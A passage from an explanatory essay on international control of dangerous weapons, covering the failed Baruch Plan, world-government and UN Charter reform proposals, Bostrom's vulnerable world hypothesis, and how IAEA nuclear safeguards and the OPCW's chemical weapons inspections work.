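The Soviet position later shifted slightly. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on Stalin's files, describes an October 1946 letter in which Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, a physicist advising the Soviet delegation, warned that Moscow appeared to oppose verification altogether. The following month Stalin approved a proposal for permanent inspection bodies, but placed them within the Security Council system, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

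At the end of December the UN commission approved a report containing Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The vote was not binding, and the report went to the Security Council, where a Soviet veto was certain. By early 1947 the plan was a dead letter, in the words of a history from OSTI, the US Energy Department's information office, though discussion continued into 1948. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

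### Why the plan failed

One account attributes the failure to Stalin. He had ordered a crash program to build a bomb in August 1945, and historians doubt he would have accepted any form of international control. Gromyko said forty years later he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb.

Others blame the American terms. Wallace complained that the Soviet Union's only bargaining advantages were American ignorance of its uranium deposits and of its scientific progress, and that Baruch wanted it to give up both before he decided whether to continue. The plan began with a survey of raw materials, while the United States would keep its bombs until much later. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto, because the United States could have stopped after the survey having lost almost nothing. Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), cited in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*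 (2025), conclude that Moscow rejected the plan because it looked like an attempt to cement American dominance.

Both accounts could be true, and Gromyko's remark supports both. He added that Stalin fully understood that Truman would not give up atomic weapons either. Zaidi and Dafoe think the failure had several causes, each sufficient on its own. They think Washington had stopped hoping for agreement by mid-1946, and that both it and Moscow carried on mainly for propaganda. They concede that historians know much less about the Soviet side.

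Inspection also posed a problem that better diplomacy could not have solved. Inspectors thorough enough to reassure Washington would have learned where the Soviet atomic plants were, and the United States, the only country with atomic bombs, could have used that information to bomb them. This problem arises whenever one side has a weapon and the other is still building it. Zaidi and Dafoe think agreement would have needed very different circumstances, such as equal military power or Stalin's death in 1945.

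Some people then advocated threats instead of persuasion. In 1949 the military analyst George Eliot proposed giving Moscow an ultimatum to accept the Baruch Plan or have its atomic facilities bombed. The philosopher and lifelong peace campaigner Bertrand Russell had also called for the United States to threaten war as part of a plan for lasting world order.

### The Chicago constitution

Baruch had said that safety lay in eliminating war, and world federalists took this literally. They wanted a world government with its own laws, taxes and courts, and with authority over national governments roughly like that of the US federal government over the states. In 1948 Albert Einstein argued that only a world government could remove the atomic danger. He was replying to a group of Soviet scientists who had attacked the idea as a cover for American domination.

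In March of that year a committee of scholars led by Robert Hutchins, the chancellor of the University of Chicago, published its *Preliminary Draft of a World Constitution*. Voters would elect one delegate for every million people to a Federal Convention. This rule alone would have given control to the most populous countries, so the drafters divided the world into nine regions. Each region, whatever its population, would get nine seats on the law-making Council, and the Convention would fill another 18 from anywhere, for a total of 99.

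The Convention would also elect a president for a single six-year term. The federal government could levy taxes and limit national weapons. A Chamber of Guardians, made up of the president and six others, would command its armed forces, so that no single person controlled them. A Tribune of the People would defend individuals and minorities against the government.

The drafters had clearly thought about abuse of power, but they said much less about why the Soviet Union and the United States would join, or how either could disarm without becoming vulnerable to the other.

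### Clark and Sohn's plan

Grenville Clark, a New York lawyer, and Louis Sohn, a Harvard law professor, concentrated on those problems. They began in the early 1950s, when many people expected a conference in 1955 to revise the UN Charter. Their book *World Peace Through World Law* (1958, with later editions in 1960 and 1966) rewrote the Charter article by article. Their revised UN would have binding powers over disarmament and the prevention of war but would leave most other matters to governments.

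They proposed replacing one vote per country with a scale based on population. China, India, the Soviet Union and the United States would each have 30 representatives in the General Assembly, and the number would fall in steps to one for the smallest states. The steps were deliberately crude, so China would have had as many seats as the United States despite having almost four times as many people. This made it a little easier to win support for the scheme in Washington. A 17-member Executive Council, answerable to the Assembly and with no veto, would replace the Security Council.

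Disarmament would start with a freeze and a count of every country's weapons. Once inspectors had verified the count, all countries would cut each type of weapon by a tenth of the original number every year for ten years, until they had only lightly armed police. If one country started with 1,000 bombers and its rival with 500, they would have 500 and 250 after five years, and the ratio would still be two to one. This would address one of the main Soviet complaints about Baruch's stages, because neither country would have to disarm first.

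The plan's weak point is that countries could hide weapons. If the smaller country hid 50 bombers, they would hardly matter in the first year, but by the tenth they would be the only bombers left in the world. Inspectors would therefore have to be most reliable near the end of disarmament, when missing hidden weapons would be most dangerous. Clark and Sohn gave inspectors regular access to declared sites and let them search other sites with the approval of a UN regional court, somewhat as police obtain a warrant.

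Members could not withdraw, and if a country cheated, the UN could send its own army, the Peace Force. The force would have between 200,000 and 600,000 full-time volunteers and a larger reserve, and no more than 3% of it could be citizens of any one country. It would not normally have nuclear weapons, but a separate UN authority would keep a stock that the Assembly could release if a country used a hidden bomb or was about to use one.

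Parts of this program soon reached governments. In September 1961 the American negotiator John McCloy, who had served on Acheson's committee in 1946, and his Soviet counterpart Valerian Zorin agreed on principles for general and complete disarmament, including a UN peace force. The General Assembly welcomed the principles without dissent. But McCloy also wanted inspectors to check the forces each country kept as well as the weapons it destroyed, and Zorin would not accept this. Without checks on the forces kept, nobody could have found the 50 bombers in the example above.

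### The New Shape Prize

Interest in designs on this scale faded during the Cold War. In November 2016 the Global Challenges Foundation, created by the Swedish investor Laszlo Szombatfalvy, tried to revive it by announcing a $5 million competition for better ways to manage global catastrophic risks. The foundation was mainly concerned with climate change, other large-scale environmental damage and political violence, including weapons of mass destruction. Entrants had to explain how their system would make decisions, fund itself and prevent abuses of power. The system also had to be acceptable to major states in the foreseeable future.

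The foundation received 2,702 entries from 122 countries. In May 2018, at a forum in Stockholm, three winning entries shared $1.8 million.

Augusto Lopez-Claros, Arthur Dahl and Maja Groff proposed a revised UN Charter that drew heavily on the work of Clark and Sohn. The General Assembly would use weighted voting and could make binding law in a few areas, such as security and the global environment. An executive council without a veto would replace the Security Council and could call on a standing peace force. A state that threatened all others could therefore receive a binding order and ultimately face military force.

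Natalie Samarasinghe, who then ran the United Nations Association in Britain, wanted the UN to hand much of its development work to other organizations over time and concentrate on tasks that only it could do. This might leave the UN with more money and attention for catastrophic risks, but would give it no new power over governments that created such risks.

Soushiant Zanganehpour, an entrepreneur, proposed using AI to help large numbers of citizens discuss global problems and develop solutions. Such a system might reveal neglected dangers sooner, but governments could still ignore the citizens' conclusions.

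The foundation had asked for something both effective and acceptable to major states, but no winning proposal seems to have been both. Samarasinghe and Zanganehpour asked little enough of the great powers to be plausible. Lopez-Claros and his colleagues would have given the UN real authority, but only if the five permanent members gave up their veto.

No government adopted any of the three designs. Lopez-Claros, Dahl and Groff expanded theirs into a 2020 book, and Zanganehpour developed a software company around his. The Global Challenges Foundation turned to a narrower goal. It now supports a campaign for a conference to review the Charter, according to its *Article 109 coalition launches at UNGA* (2025).

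### Bostrom's vulnerable world

In "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom makes a more abstract case for strong global governance. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been beneficial and some mixed, but so far none has been a black ball, his name for a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Humanity cannot uninvent a technology, and Bostrom thinks it has avoided a black ball mostly by luck.

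In his main example, he asks what would have happened if anyone could make a nuclear bomb from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. The whole Acheson-Lilienthal scheme relied on uranium being scarce and on enrichment requiring a large industrial plant. Without those constraints, an authority would have nothing to own, and first one person and then another would destroy a city.

The argument depends on three features of the present world, which Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". States have only a limited ability to stop their citizens from secretly doing something very harmful, and only a limited ability to solve problems that require them to cooperate. People's motives also vary so much that a few would use almost any weapon. If technology keeps advancing under these conditions, he argues, it may eventually reach a point where devastation is extremely likely.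 He defines devastation as a loss at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population.

If a black ball were a weapon that individuals could build at home, governments would need preventive policing close to total surveillance. Bostrom imagines everyone wearing a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones. If the danger came from states instead, for instance because whoever struck first would win, domestic policing would not help, and the world would need a body able to restrain even great powers. Global governance would also matter for homemade weapons, because one country that refused to police its citizens could endanger all the others.

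Bostrom shows that certain technologies would make strong global governance necessary. He does not claim to know that the urn contains a black ball, and he does not recommend building the surveillance system now. Neither he nor anyone else has much evidence about how likely such technologies are.

### The danger of a lasting tyranny

The oldest objection to a world authority is that it could itself be a global catastrophe. Immanuel Kant warned in 1795 that a single state ruling all the others would end in a soulless despotism. The legal scholar Anne-Marie Slaughter, whom Day quotes, called world government "both infeasible and undesirable" in 2004.

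The most detailed version of the case is the economist Bryan Caplan's "The Totalitarian Threat" (2008). Totalitarian governments have so far been fairly short-lived, he argues, partly because they had rivals. Some lost wars to freer countries. Others lost faith in their own system when they saw how much richer those countries were, and people who could leave did. A totalitarian world government would have no rivals to lose to or compare itself with, its people would have nowhere to flee, and better surveillance could help it find dissenters early. Caplan guessed that there was a 5% chance of such a government emerging within the next thousand years and lasting at least a thousand more. The figure is no firmer than Ord's one in six for a humanity-ending catastrophe, but a body that prevented some disasters could still do more harm than good if it made permanent tyranny much more likely.

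Defenders can answer that a world authority need not do everything. The Atomic Development Authority would have owned uranium and reactors, but it would have had no army, and its plants would have been scattered to make them hard to seize all at once. It is hard to see how it could have ruled the world. Clark and Sohn's UN is more worrying because it would have had the only large army left and access to the only legal nuclear weapons. Their 3% limit and the separate custody of the bombs would have made a coup harder to organize, but would have done less to prevent an Assembly majority from misusing the force lawfully, and no outside power could have stopped such a majority.

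Bostrom's surveillance scheme is even more dangerous, because the officials watching for bomb-makers could also watch for opponents. He acknowledges this risk, and says his argument gives a reason for stronger governance that other reasons might outweigh. The objection is strongest when the hazard is easiest to hide, because an agency looking for a weapon that fits in a kitchen has to search everywhere, while a uranium authority can limit itself to a few hundred sites.

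### What UN members have agreed to

The proposals UN members have discussed since then are much more modest. In 2021 the Secretary-General, António Guterres, suggested an Emergency Platform for "complex global shocks", such as a severe pandemic or a major cyberattack. It would be a set of procedures, agreed in advance, for quickly bringing together governments, UN agencies, banks and companies when a crisis spread across several fields. It would have no inspectors and could not compel anyone to act. Because it would start only after a shock had begun, it could do little to prevent a catastrophe, though it could limit the damage.

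Even this worried some governments. In the Pact for the Future, which the General Assembly adopted in September 2024, leaders asked the Secretary-General to develop protocols for convening emergency platforms, but specified that each platform would last for a limited time and not become a standing institution.

The Pact is not legally binding, but it recognizes that some global challenges could "overwhelm and threaten all of humanity". Russia tried to amend it at the last moment to say that the UN must not intervene in matters within states' domestic jurisdiction. African states moved to take no action on the amendment, and their motion passed by 143 votes to 7. *Negotiation Process-Design Is Key for Article 109 UN Charter Review* (Bellion-Jourdan, 2026) reports that delegates in later negotiations have argued about whether their texts should refer to the Pact at all.

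Changing the veto would require amending the UN Charter. One route is Article 109, which allows a conference of all members to review the Charter. The founders included it in 1945 as a concession to states that disliked the veto, and promised to consider holding a conference within ten years. In 1955 the General Assembly decided to hold one "at an appropriate time" and appointed a committee to choose the date. The committee kept recommending delay until it stopped meeting in the late 1960s, and the conference never took place.

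Campaigners have recently revived the idea. The leaders of India, Brazil and South Africa called for a review conference in November 2024, and a coalition of civil society groups launched a campaign for one in 2025. Truthdig's *Momentum, Finally, To Change the UN Charter* reports that Romania, India and Andorra raised the subject at the UN within a few weeks in mid-2026. The Article 109 Coalition's *Former world leaders call for invoking Article 109 in Madrid* (2026) reports that the Club de Madrid, a forum of former heads of state and government, endorsed a conference in June. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, told the Assembly in September that the Charter should be reviewed, but did not explicitly ask for a conference.

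As of November 2026, the UN General Assembly had not voted to call a conference to review the Charter. The Global Governance Forum's *Article 109, for a renewed UN Charter* sets targets of a resolution in 2027 and a conference in 2030. Lopez-Claros, one of the New Shape Prize winners, leads the forum.

Two-thirds of the Assembly and any nine members of the Security Council can call the conference, and no permanent member can veto that decision. But a change takes effect only when 129 of the 193 members have ratified it, including all five permanent members (Ryan 2026, *Reviewing the UN Charter*), so any of the five could negotiate for years and then refuse to ratify. Ordinary amendments under Article 108 require the same ratifications.

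A conference could also make the Charter worse, for instance by weakening its commitments on human rights. Heba Aly, director of the Article 109 Coalition, replied in CIVICUS's *A new world order is going to emerge* (2026) that efforts to roll back such norms have failed to win two-thirds of the Assembly, the share needed to recommend a change. This is reassuring about the Charter's text, but non-binding declarations could still do damage.

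Ryan sees value in a conference even if every amendment fails. Members could agree to apply the rarely observed rule that a party to a dispute must abstain when the Council votes on settling it peacefully. They could also build on a 2022 decision that requires the Assembly to hold a debate within ten working days of any veto. Neither step would stop a permanent member from blocking sanctions over a dangerous weapon, because the abstention rule does not apply to votes under Chapter VII.

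The most encouraging precedent dates from 1963, when the General Assembly voted to enlarge the Security Council from 11 members to 15. France and the Soviet Union voted against it, and Britain and the United States abstained. All five permanent members still ratified the amendment by August 1965, under pressure from the many newly independent states. But it only added seats, and each of the five kept its veto.

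## The IAEA and nuclear safeguards

After the Soviet Union and Britain had tested their own bombs, the United States gave up trying to keep atomic technology to itself. In December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed an agency that would help other countries use atomic energy for power, medicine and farming, provided they did not use the help to make weapons. The IAEA opened in Vienna in 1957. It had inspectors but, unlike the international authority proposed in the Baruch Plan, did not own nuclear plants.

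### The bargain

The agency's 1957 Statute gives inspectors broad rights, including access at all times to all places and data, but only for projects that the agency has assisted or that governments have asked it to monitor. In the 1960s, a country could therefore buy one reactor under inspection and build another beside it without inspection.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, closed that gap for most countries. States without nuclear weapons promised never to acquire them and to put all their peaceful nuclear material under IAEA safeguards, which consist of accounting, monitoring and inspection. In return, they kept the right to civilian nuclear technology. The five states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 promised not to help others acquire nuclear weapons and to negotiate in good faith toward disarmament.

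How much inspectors may see therefore depends on which kind of agreement a state has. The IAEA's safeguards statement for 2024 covered 190 states.

| States | What the IAEA may check |
|---|---|
| 182 states with comprehensive agreements, nearly all of them NPT members without nuclear weapons | All nuclear material in peaceful use |
| China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States | Facilities that the state offers and the agency selects |
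| India, Israel and Pakistan, which never joined the NPT | Only the particular facilities and materials named in their agreements |

North Korea is missing from the list because it expelled the inspectors in 2009.

Comprehensive agreements have exceptions too. A state may take uranium out of safeguards for a military use other than explosives, such as fueling a submarine. No state has yet done this, but *Agenda item 5(c): The Safeguards Implementation Report for 2025* (2026), from the Australian Permanent Mission to the United Nations in Vienna, mentions talks with the agency over the submarines Australia plans to acquire. The precedent matters because American and British submarines run on weapons-grade uranium.

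States with little or no nuclear material can sign a "small quantities protocol", which simplifies the rules. Under the original 1974 version, they did not have to report their initial stock, and inspectors had no right to check it. In 2005 the Board of Governors decided that this was a weakness and approved a stricter text. Thirteen states still had the old one in mid-2025, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025), and the agency no longer draws any conclusion about those states. Saudi Arabia, which has announced plans for a large nuclear program, kept its old protocol until 2024.

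### How a safeguards cycle works

NTI's *Understanding IAEA Safeguards* quotes the formal aim of safeguards as the "timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material" to weapons or unknown purposes. Diversion means taking material away from its declared use.

The cycle begins when the government declares its nuclear material and the design of each plant to the agency. It must also report a new plant as soon as it decides to build one. Inspectors then compare each design with the actual building, looking for features such as an extra pipe or an unexplained exit.

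Accounting for nuclear material works much as it does for money in a bank. If a plant starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 40 kg and ships out 30 kg, it should have 110 kg left. If the operator measures only 109.6 kg, the missing 0.4 kg is "material unaccounted for". The plutonium may be stuck in the pipes, the measurements may be wrong, or someone may have taken it.

Material accounting works well for fuel rods, which inspectors can count, and less well for liquids and powders. Japan's reprocessing plant at Rokkasho, designed to extract plutonium from used fuel, would separate about 8,000 kg a year at full capacity. A measuring error of 1% would be 80 kg, ten times what the IAEA considers enough for a bomb. Accounting alone could not rule out a theft of that size, so the agency also needs to balance the accounts frequently and use instruments that follow the material through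 the plant.

Seals and cameras save inspectors from measuring everything again at each visit. If a seal on a container is intact and the camera has recorded nobody near it, the last measurement is still valid. Once there is a gap in this monitoring, inspectors have to measure the material again, which is difficult if it has moved.

During an inspection, IAEA inspectors compare the operator's books with the state's reports and measure a random sample of the items. Suppose a store has 100 cans with 1 kg of plutonium each, and the operator has emptied eight of them. An inspector who checks 20 cans at random has about an 84% chance of picking at least one empty can. The operator could instead remove 80 grams from every can. A rough check might miss that, so inspectors also measure a few cans very precisely.

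The IAEA's safeguards glossary lists other tricks, including using dummy fuel rods and borrowing material from another plant for the day of the inspection. Inspectors can counter this borrowing by visiting both plants at the same time.

Analysts in Vienna then combine the inspection results with satellite images, trade data and published research. For each country, they identify the ways it could obtain enough material for a bomb and estimate how long each would take. The agency gives the most attention to routes that would take two years or less or that involve the most sensitive material. This approach also lets it spend less time on countries with only a few harmless facilities.

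The secretariat reports its conclusions for every state to the Board of Governors each year, usually in June. The Statute requires the Board to report any non-compliance it finds to the Security Council.

### How much is enough for a bomb, and how fast

A significant quantity is the approximate amount of nuclear material with which the IAEA cannot rule out someone making a bomb. It allows for material lost during manufacture. It is 8 kg for plutonium. For highly enriched uranium (at least 20% the isotope uranium-235), it is 25 kg of uranium-235, not counting other isotopes.

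The agency also estimates how long a well-prepared state would need to turn each material into metal bomb parts, and it considers these times when setting its detection goals.

| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make metal bomb parts | Usual detection goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, not in used fuel | 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days from metal; 1–3 weeks from compounds | One month |
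| The same materials in used reactor fuel | The same | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Natural or low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | One year |

The agency estimates that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60% before the attacks on its nuclear sites (Kelly, 2026, *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says*). At 60%, that contains 0.60 × 440.9, or about 265 kg, of uranium-235, which is 10.6 significant quantities of 25 kg each. About 42 kg of this enriched uranium therefore counts as enough for one bomb. Inspectors were supposed to check such material every month, according to an IAEA (2025) report, but they have not been able to verify it since June 2025.

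The one-month detection goal is longer than a fully prepared state would need to make a weapon's metal parts, so the state could finish them between two visits. It would still have to assemble the weapon, and it would need to have built and tested everything else in advance. The agency has also not always met its detection goals. In 2000, according to the Washington think tank FDD (2017), it fully met the quantity goal at 88% of the 276 facilities with plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and the timeliness goal at 85%.

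Critics also think the amounts are too large. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* presents the case that they are about eight times too high, because a skilled designer could make a smaller bomb with far less material. On that view, 1 kg of plutonium would be enough for a bomb, and Iran's stockpile would be enough for about 85 bombs instead of ten or eleven. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kg of plutonium, so 8 kg is not the minimum. It is a reasonable figure for a state's first, fairly simple design, but relying on it would give false comfort about an experienced weapons program. Cutting it to an eighth would require much more inspection than member states have been willing to pay for.

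### How Iraq hid a weapons program

Iraq joined the NPT in 1969, and by the 1980s inspectors were visiting its research center at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, about twice a year. They checked the fuel for the center's research reactors and found none missing. In other buildings at the same complex, Iraqi scientists were working on ways to enrich uranium for a bomb.

The inspectors had routine access only to particular points in the buildings that Iraq had declared, so they could not enter a neighboring undeclared building as part of a routine inspection. The agency could request a "special inspection" elsewhere, but it needed a reason to suspect something and had never used this right to search for a hidden plant.

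Iraq's main enrichment method used calutrons, large electromagnets that separate uranium isotopes. The United States had used them in the Second World War and then abandoned them as too inefficient, and much of the design was in the open literature. The Acheson-Lilienthal consultants had feared a secret plant that used a principle unknown to inspectors. Iraq's method was more than 40 years old, but both inspectors and Western intelligence agencies missed the calutrons.

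Inspectors with exceptional powers discovered the program only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, when they followed up a defector's account and satellite photographs. They found a calutron plant at Tarmiya, north of Baghdad, a second one under construction, work on centrifuges and a site for designing the weapon. Iraq had enriched roughly a kilogram of uranium by then, none of it to weapons grade.

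After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq also began a crash program to extract highly enriched uranium from its declared reactor fuel, which contained enough for about one bomb. Inspectors visited in November and found nothing missing. Iraq hoped to have a weapon by April 1991, and inspections every six months might not have detected the diversion in time. The bombing of Tuwaitha in January 1991 interrupted the work.

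Safeguards failed to detect the secret plants, which they were not designed to find. They might well have missed the diversion too, even though detecting diversion was their purpose.

### The Additional Protocol

The agency began with changes that needed no new treaty. In 1992 the Board required governments to report new plants when they decided to build them. Previously, governments could wait until about six months before nuclear material arrived. The Board also reaffirmed the agency's right to carry out special inspections. North Korea refused one the next year, and the agency has rarely tried to use this power since.

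Other changes imposed new obligations, so they needed each state's consent. In 1993 the secretariat started a review called Programme 93+2, and in 1997 the Board approved a Model Additional Protocol, which each state can add to its safeguards agreement. A state that accepts it must declare much more, including its uranium mines, nuclear research that involves no nuclear material, factories making parts for centrifuges, exports of specialized equipment, and every building on a nuclear site. The last requirement would have forced Iraq either to admit what the neighboring buildings at Tuwaitha were for or to lie about them.

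Inspectors also gain "complementary access", which usually lets them go anywhere on a nuclear site with 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already there. Elsewhere they can visit to settle a question about the state's declaration or to take environmental samples. They take these samples by wiping surfaces with small cotton cloths, which a laboratory checks for microscopic particles of uranium or plutonium. Enrichment plants leak traces that are very hard to clean up, and the mix of isotopes in a single particle can show how highly enriched the uranium is.

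Inspectors need a reason to visit a place that the state has not declared, so people exaggerate when they describe this access as inspection anywhere, at any time. The state may shield commercial secrets and, if it cannot provide access to such a place, may offer another way of answering the inspectors' question. It can also refuse, and then the matter goes to the Board.

Wider declarations can help even without a search, as they did in South Korea. In 2004, months after its protocol took effect, the government told the agency that South Korean scientists had secretly enriched a fraction of a gram of uranium four years earlier, some of it to 77%. The Board expressed serious concern but did not find South Korea in non-compliance. The quantities were tiny and the government cooperated, and its close alliance with the United States probably also helped.

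### Who has not accepted it

The NPT does not require the Additional Protocol. In mid-2025, 144 states had it in force and 47 others with safeguards agreements did not. Most of the 47 have little nuclear activity, but they include Argentina and Brazil, which have enrichment plants and point to their joint inspection agency as a substitute. Egypt objects to taking on more duties as long as Israel stays outside the NPT. Iran applied the protocol for some years without ratifying it, and stopped in 2021.

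Saudi Arabia has not signed either. The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA chief praises US-Saudi nuclear deal despite inspection gaps* describes a planned agreement with the United States that would allow inspections at as little as two hours' notice, but only at declared sites. Iraq exploited the same limitation. The agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, nevertheless called the terms "very satisfactory". He was running for UN secretary-general at the time, and the United States could veto his candidacy. His judgment may have been sincere, but it is awkward for an inspectorate when its head is assessing a deal made by a government whose approval he needs.

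### The agency's work in figures

In 2025 the IAEA carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications across 191 states, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). It also collected nearly 1,000 samples, maintained nearly 1,400 cameras, checked more than 24,000 seals and bought more than 2,800 commercial satellite images. Madden wrote in *Viewpoint* that the agency was applying safeguards in 192 states by July 2026.

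According to IAEA figures for 2023, the agency had 848 safeguards staff, with a regular budget of €162 million and another €28 million in voluntary contributions. They were responsible for 235,939 significant quantities of nuclear material, each roughly enough for one bomb, so the agency spent about €800 per significant quantity that year. Member states fund the regular budget according to a fixed scale, with the United States paying the largest share.

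The IAEA's workload has grown faster than its number of visits. An older IAEA brochure lists 212,814 significant quantities of nuclear material and 3,011 field verifications. By 2023 the amount of material had risen by about a tenth, but the agency still makes about 3,000 verifications a year. Remote cameras and better planning explain part of this, and one visit can cover several tasks. But the IAEA's *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* (2026) also mentions "ongoing budget constraints", which probably forced some of the savings.

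The agency's strongest finding is the "broader conclusion" that all of a state's nuclear material remains in peaceful use. To reach it, the staff must have found no sign of diversion or of undeclared material or activities anywhere in the country. They consider it only for states with both a comprehensive agreement and an Additional Protocol. For 2025 they reached it for 75 of the 191 states (39%), according to the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026). They were still evaluating another 63.

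The agency does not necessarily suspect the 61% of countries without the conclusion. Japan, Germany, Canada and South Korea, which have some of the largest civilian programs, have all received it, while many countries without it have hardly any nuclear material. Ukraine lacks it because the war prevents inspectors from verifying some of its material, but they have found nothing there that suggests a weapons program. For most of the rest, the agency can confirm only that the material it knows about is where it should be, which was also all it could confirm for Iraq in 1990, when Iraq had a secret weapons program.

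### Who caught the cheats

The Board has found six states in non-compliance.

| State | First finding | What it had hidden | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq | 1991 | Enrichment and weapons work | Defeat in war, a defector, satellite images |
| Romania | 1992 | Separation of a tiny amount of plutonium | A new government admitted it |
| North Korea | 1993 | Plutonium production | IAEA samples, supported by American satellite images |
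| Libya | 2004 | Centrifuges and a bomb design | British and American intelligence, then a confession |
| Iran | 2005 | Enrichment work | An opposition group, then IAEA inspections |
| Syria | 2011 | A reactor | Israeli and American intelligence |

The agency's own measurements provided the first hard evidence only in North Korea. Elsewhere its inspectors mostly confirmed and extended what others had revealed. Confirming and extending such findings is still valuable, because governments have reason to distrust each other's spies, and inspectors can establish facts that countries on both sides accept.

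The IAEA can take a long time to confirm a suspected nuclear site. Israel bombed a Syrian reactor in September 2007, before the agency knew of it. Inspectors who visited the following year found uranium particles, but Syria had cleared the site and then refused further access. The Board reported Syria to the Security Council in 2011, and the Council did nothing. Inspectors could not settle the matter until Bashar al-Assad fell and a new government gave them access. The European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 6 (c)* (2026) reports that, 19 years after the bombing, they confirmed the reactor, a plant that made its fuel and a store for the fuel. Syria showed them another site with large quantities of uranium, which is now under safeguards.

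A count of detected violations leaves out any states that didn't cheat because they expected to be caught. Nobody has shown that a state diverted a significant quantity of declared nuclear material while inspectors were still visiting regularly. The lack of proven cases could mean that safeguards deter diversion, or that few states wanted to divert anything.

### Did safeguards slow the spread of the bomb?

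In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them today. Defenders of the IAEA often cite this contrast, but Kennedy's figure was a warning about what could happen, and several things besides IAEA safeguards have changed since.

American alliances protected many countries that had no nuclear weapons of their own, and the United States could threaten to withdraw that protection. It pressured South Korea this way in the 1970s, and Taiwan in the 1970s and again in 1988, when it forced Taiwan to close a reactor after a senior scientist defected. Philipp Bleek and Eric Lorber found in 2014 that states with a security guarantee from a nuclear power were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. But alliances cannot explain restraint in neutral Sweden, or in Argentina and Brazil, which ended their rivalry after returning to civilian rule.

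Export controls also made a difference. India's 1974 test used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied without IAEA safeguards. The main suppliers responded by forming what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which restricts sales of sensitive equipment. These controls did not stop the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan from selling centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

These explanations partly depend on safeguards. Since 1992 the suppliers have generally refused to sell reactors or fuel to states without comprehensive safeguards, a condition that would have little effect if inspectors didn't check compliance. Threats from an ally also work better when someone can verify that the threatened government has stopped.

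Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to isolate the effect of the NPT in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016). This is difficult because states with no interest in nuclear weapons are the most willing to sign. After adjusting for states' likely willingness to join, Fuhrmann and Lupu still found that members were less likely to seek nuclear weapons. Their result supports the treaty as a whole, but doesn't show how much of the effect came from inspections and how much from members' pledge.

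Iraq offers more direct evidence about the effect of inspections. Throughout the 1980s, its declared reactor fuel contained enough highly enriched uranium for a bomb, but it did not try to use that fuel for a weapon until 1990. Meanwhile, it spent years and enormous sums on secret plants that produced almost nothing. Inspections seem to have deterred Iraq from using the declared fuel and pushed it toward a slower method. Poor management also slowed the program, as Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argues in *Unclear Physics* (2016), so safeguards were not responsible for the whole delay.

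The other half of the bargain, help with civilian nuclear technology, may have encouraged proliferation. *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow, 2014) found that states receiving IAEA help related to the nuclear fuel cycle were more likely to pursue weapons. This may be because states that already wanted a bomb asked for more help. But Iraq, at least, did train some of its weapons scientists through civilian programs, and inspectors then had to monitor expertise that the promoters of atomic energy had helped to spread.

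## The OPCW and the destruction of declared chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in January 1993 and entered into force in April 1997. Unlike the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which let five states keep their nuclear weapons, it lets no member keep chemical weapons. Its inspectors, who work for the OPCW in The Hague, therefore had to watch governments destroy whole arsenals as well as check that factories were not making new weapons.

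### What counts as a chemical weapon

Governments could not ban all poisonous chemicals, because industry needs many of them. Chlorine, which killed soldiers in 1915, is also used to disinfect drinking water. Article II of the *Chemical Weapons Convention* therefore treats a toxic chemical, or an ingredient for making one, as a chemical weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose and holds it in types and quantities that fit that purpose. Lawyers call this the general-purpose criterion.

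The permitted purposes are peaceful ones such as farming and medicine; protection against chemical weapons; military uses that do not depend on toxicity; and law enforcement. A defense laboratory may keep a few grams of the nerve agent sarin to test gas masks, but it could not justify a truckload of it. The OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?* explains that goods with ordinary civilian uses also become chemical weapons when someone intends to use them as weapons.

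The exception for law enforcement has caused trouble. Police may use tear gas on a riot, though armies may not use it as a method of warfare. In 2002 Russian forces ended a siege in a Moscow theater by pumping in an anesthetic, and more than 120 hostages died. The parties decided only in 2021, by a vote, that spraying such drugs is not legitimate law enforcement.

Inspectors cannot check everyone's intentions, so the treaty also has three lists of chemicals, called schedules, which determine what states must declare and where inspectors go. Because the schedules do not define what a chemical weapon is, the ban covers a newly invented poison as soon as someone makes it as a weapon, even if inspectors have no routine way of looking for it.

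### How inspectors verified destruction

Within 30 days of joining, a state must declare where its chemical weapons are and provide a detailed inventory. It must also declare every plant that has made such weapons since 1946. Inspectors then count the stock and can put seals on the stores while they do so.

The OPCW had to draft an inspection plan for each destruction plant at least 270 days before destruction began, and visit the plant at least 240 days before. Inspectors could install and test their instruments during the last 60 days. Once the plant was running, its operators had to tell the inspection team leader the type and number of weapons in each shipment at least four hours before it left storage.

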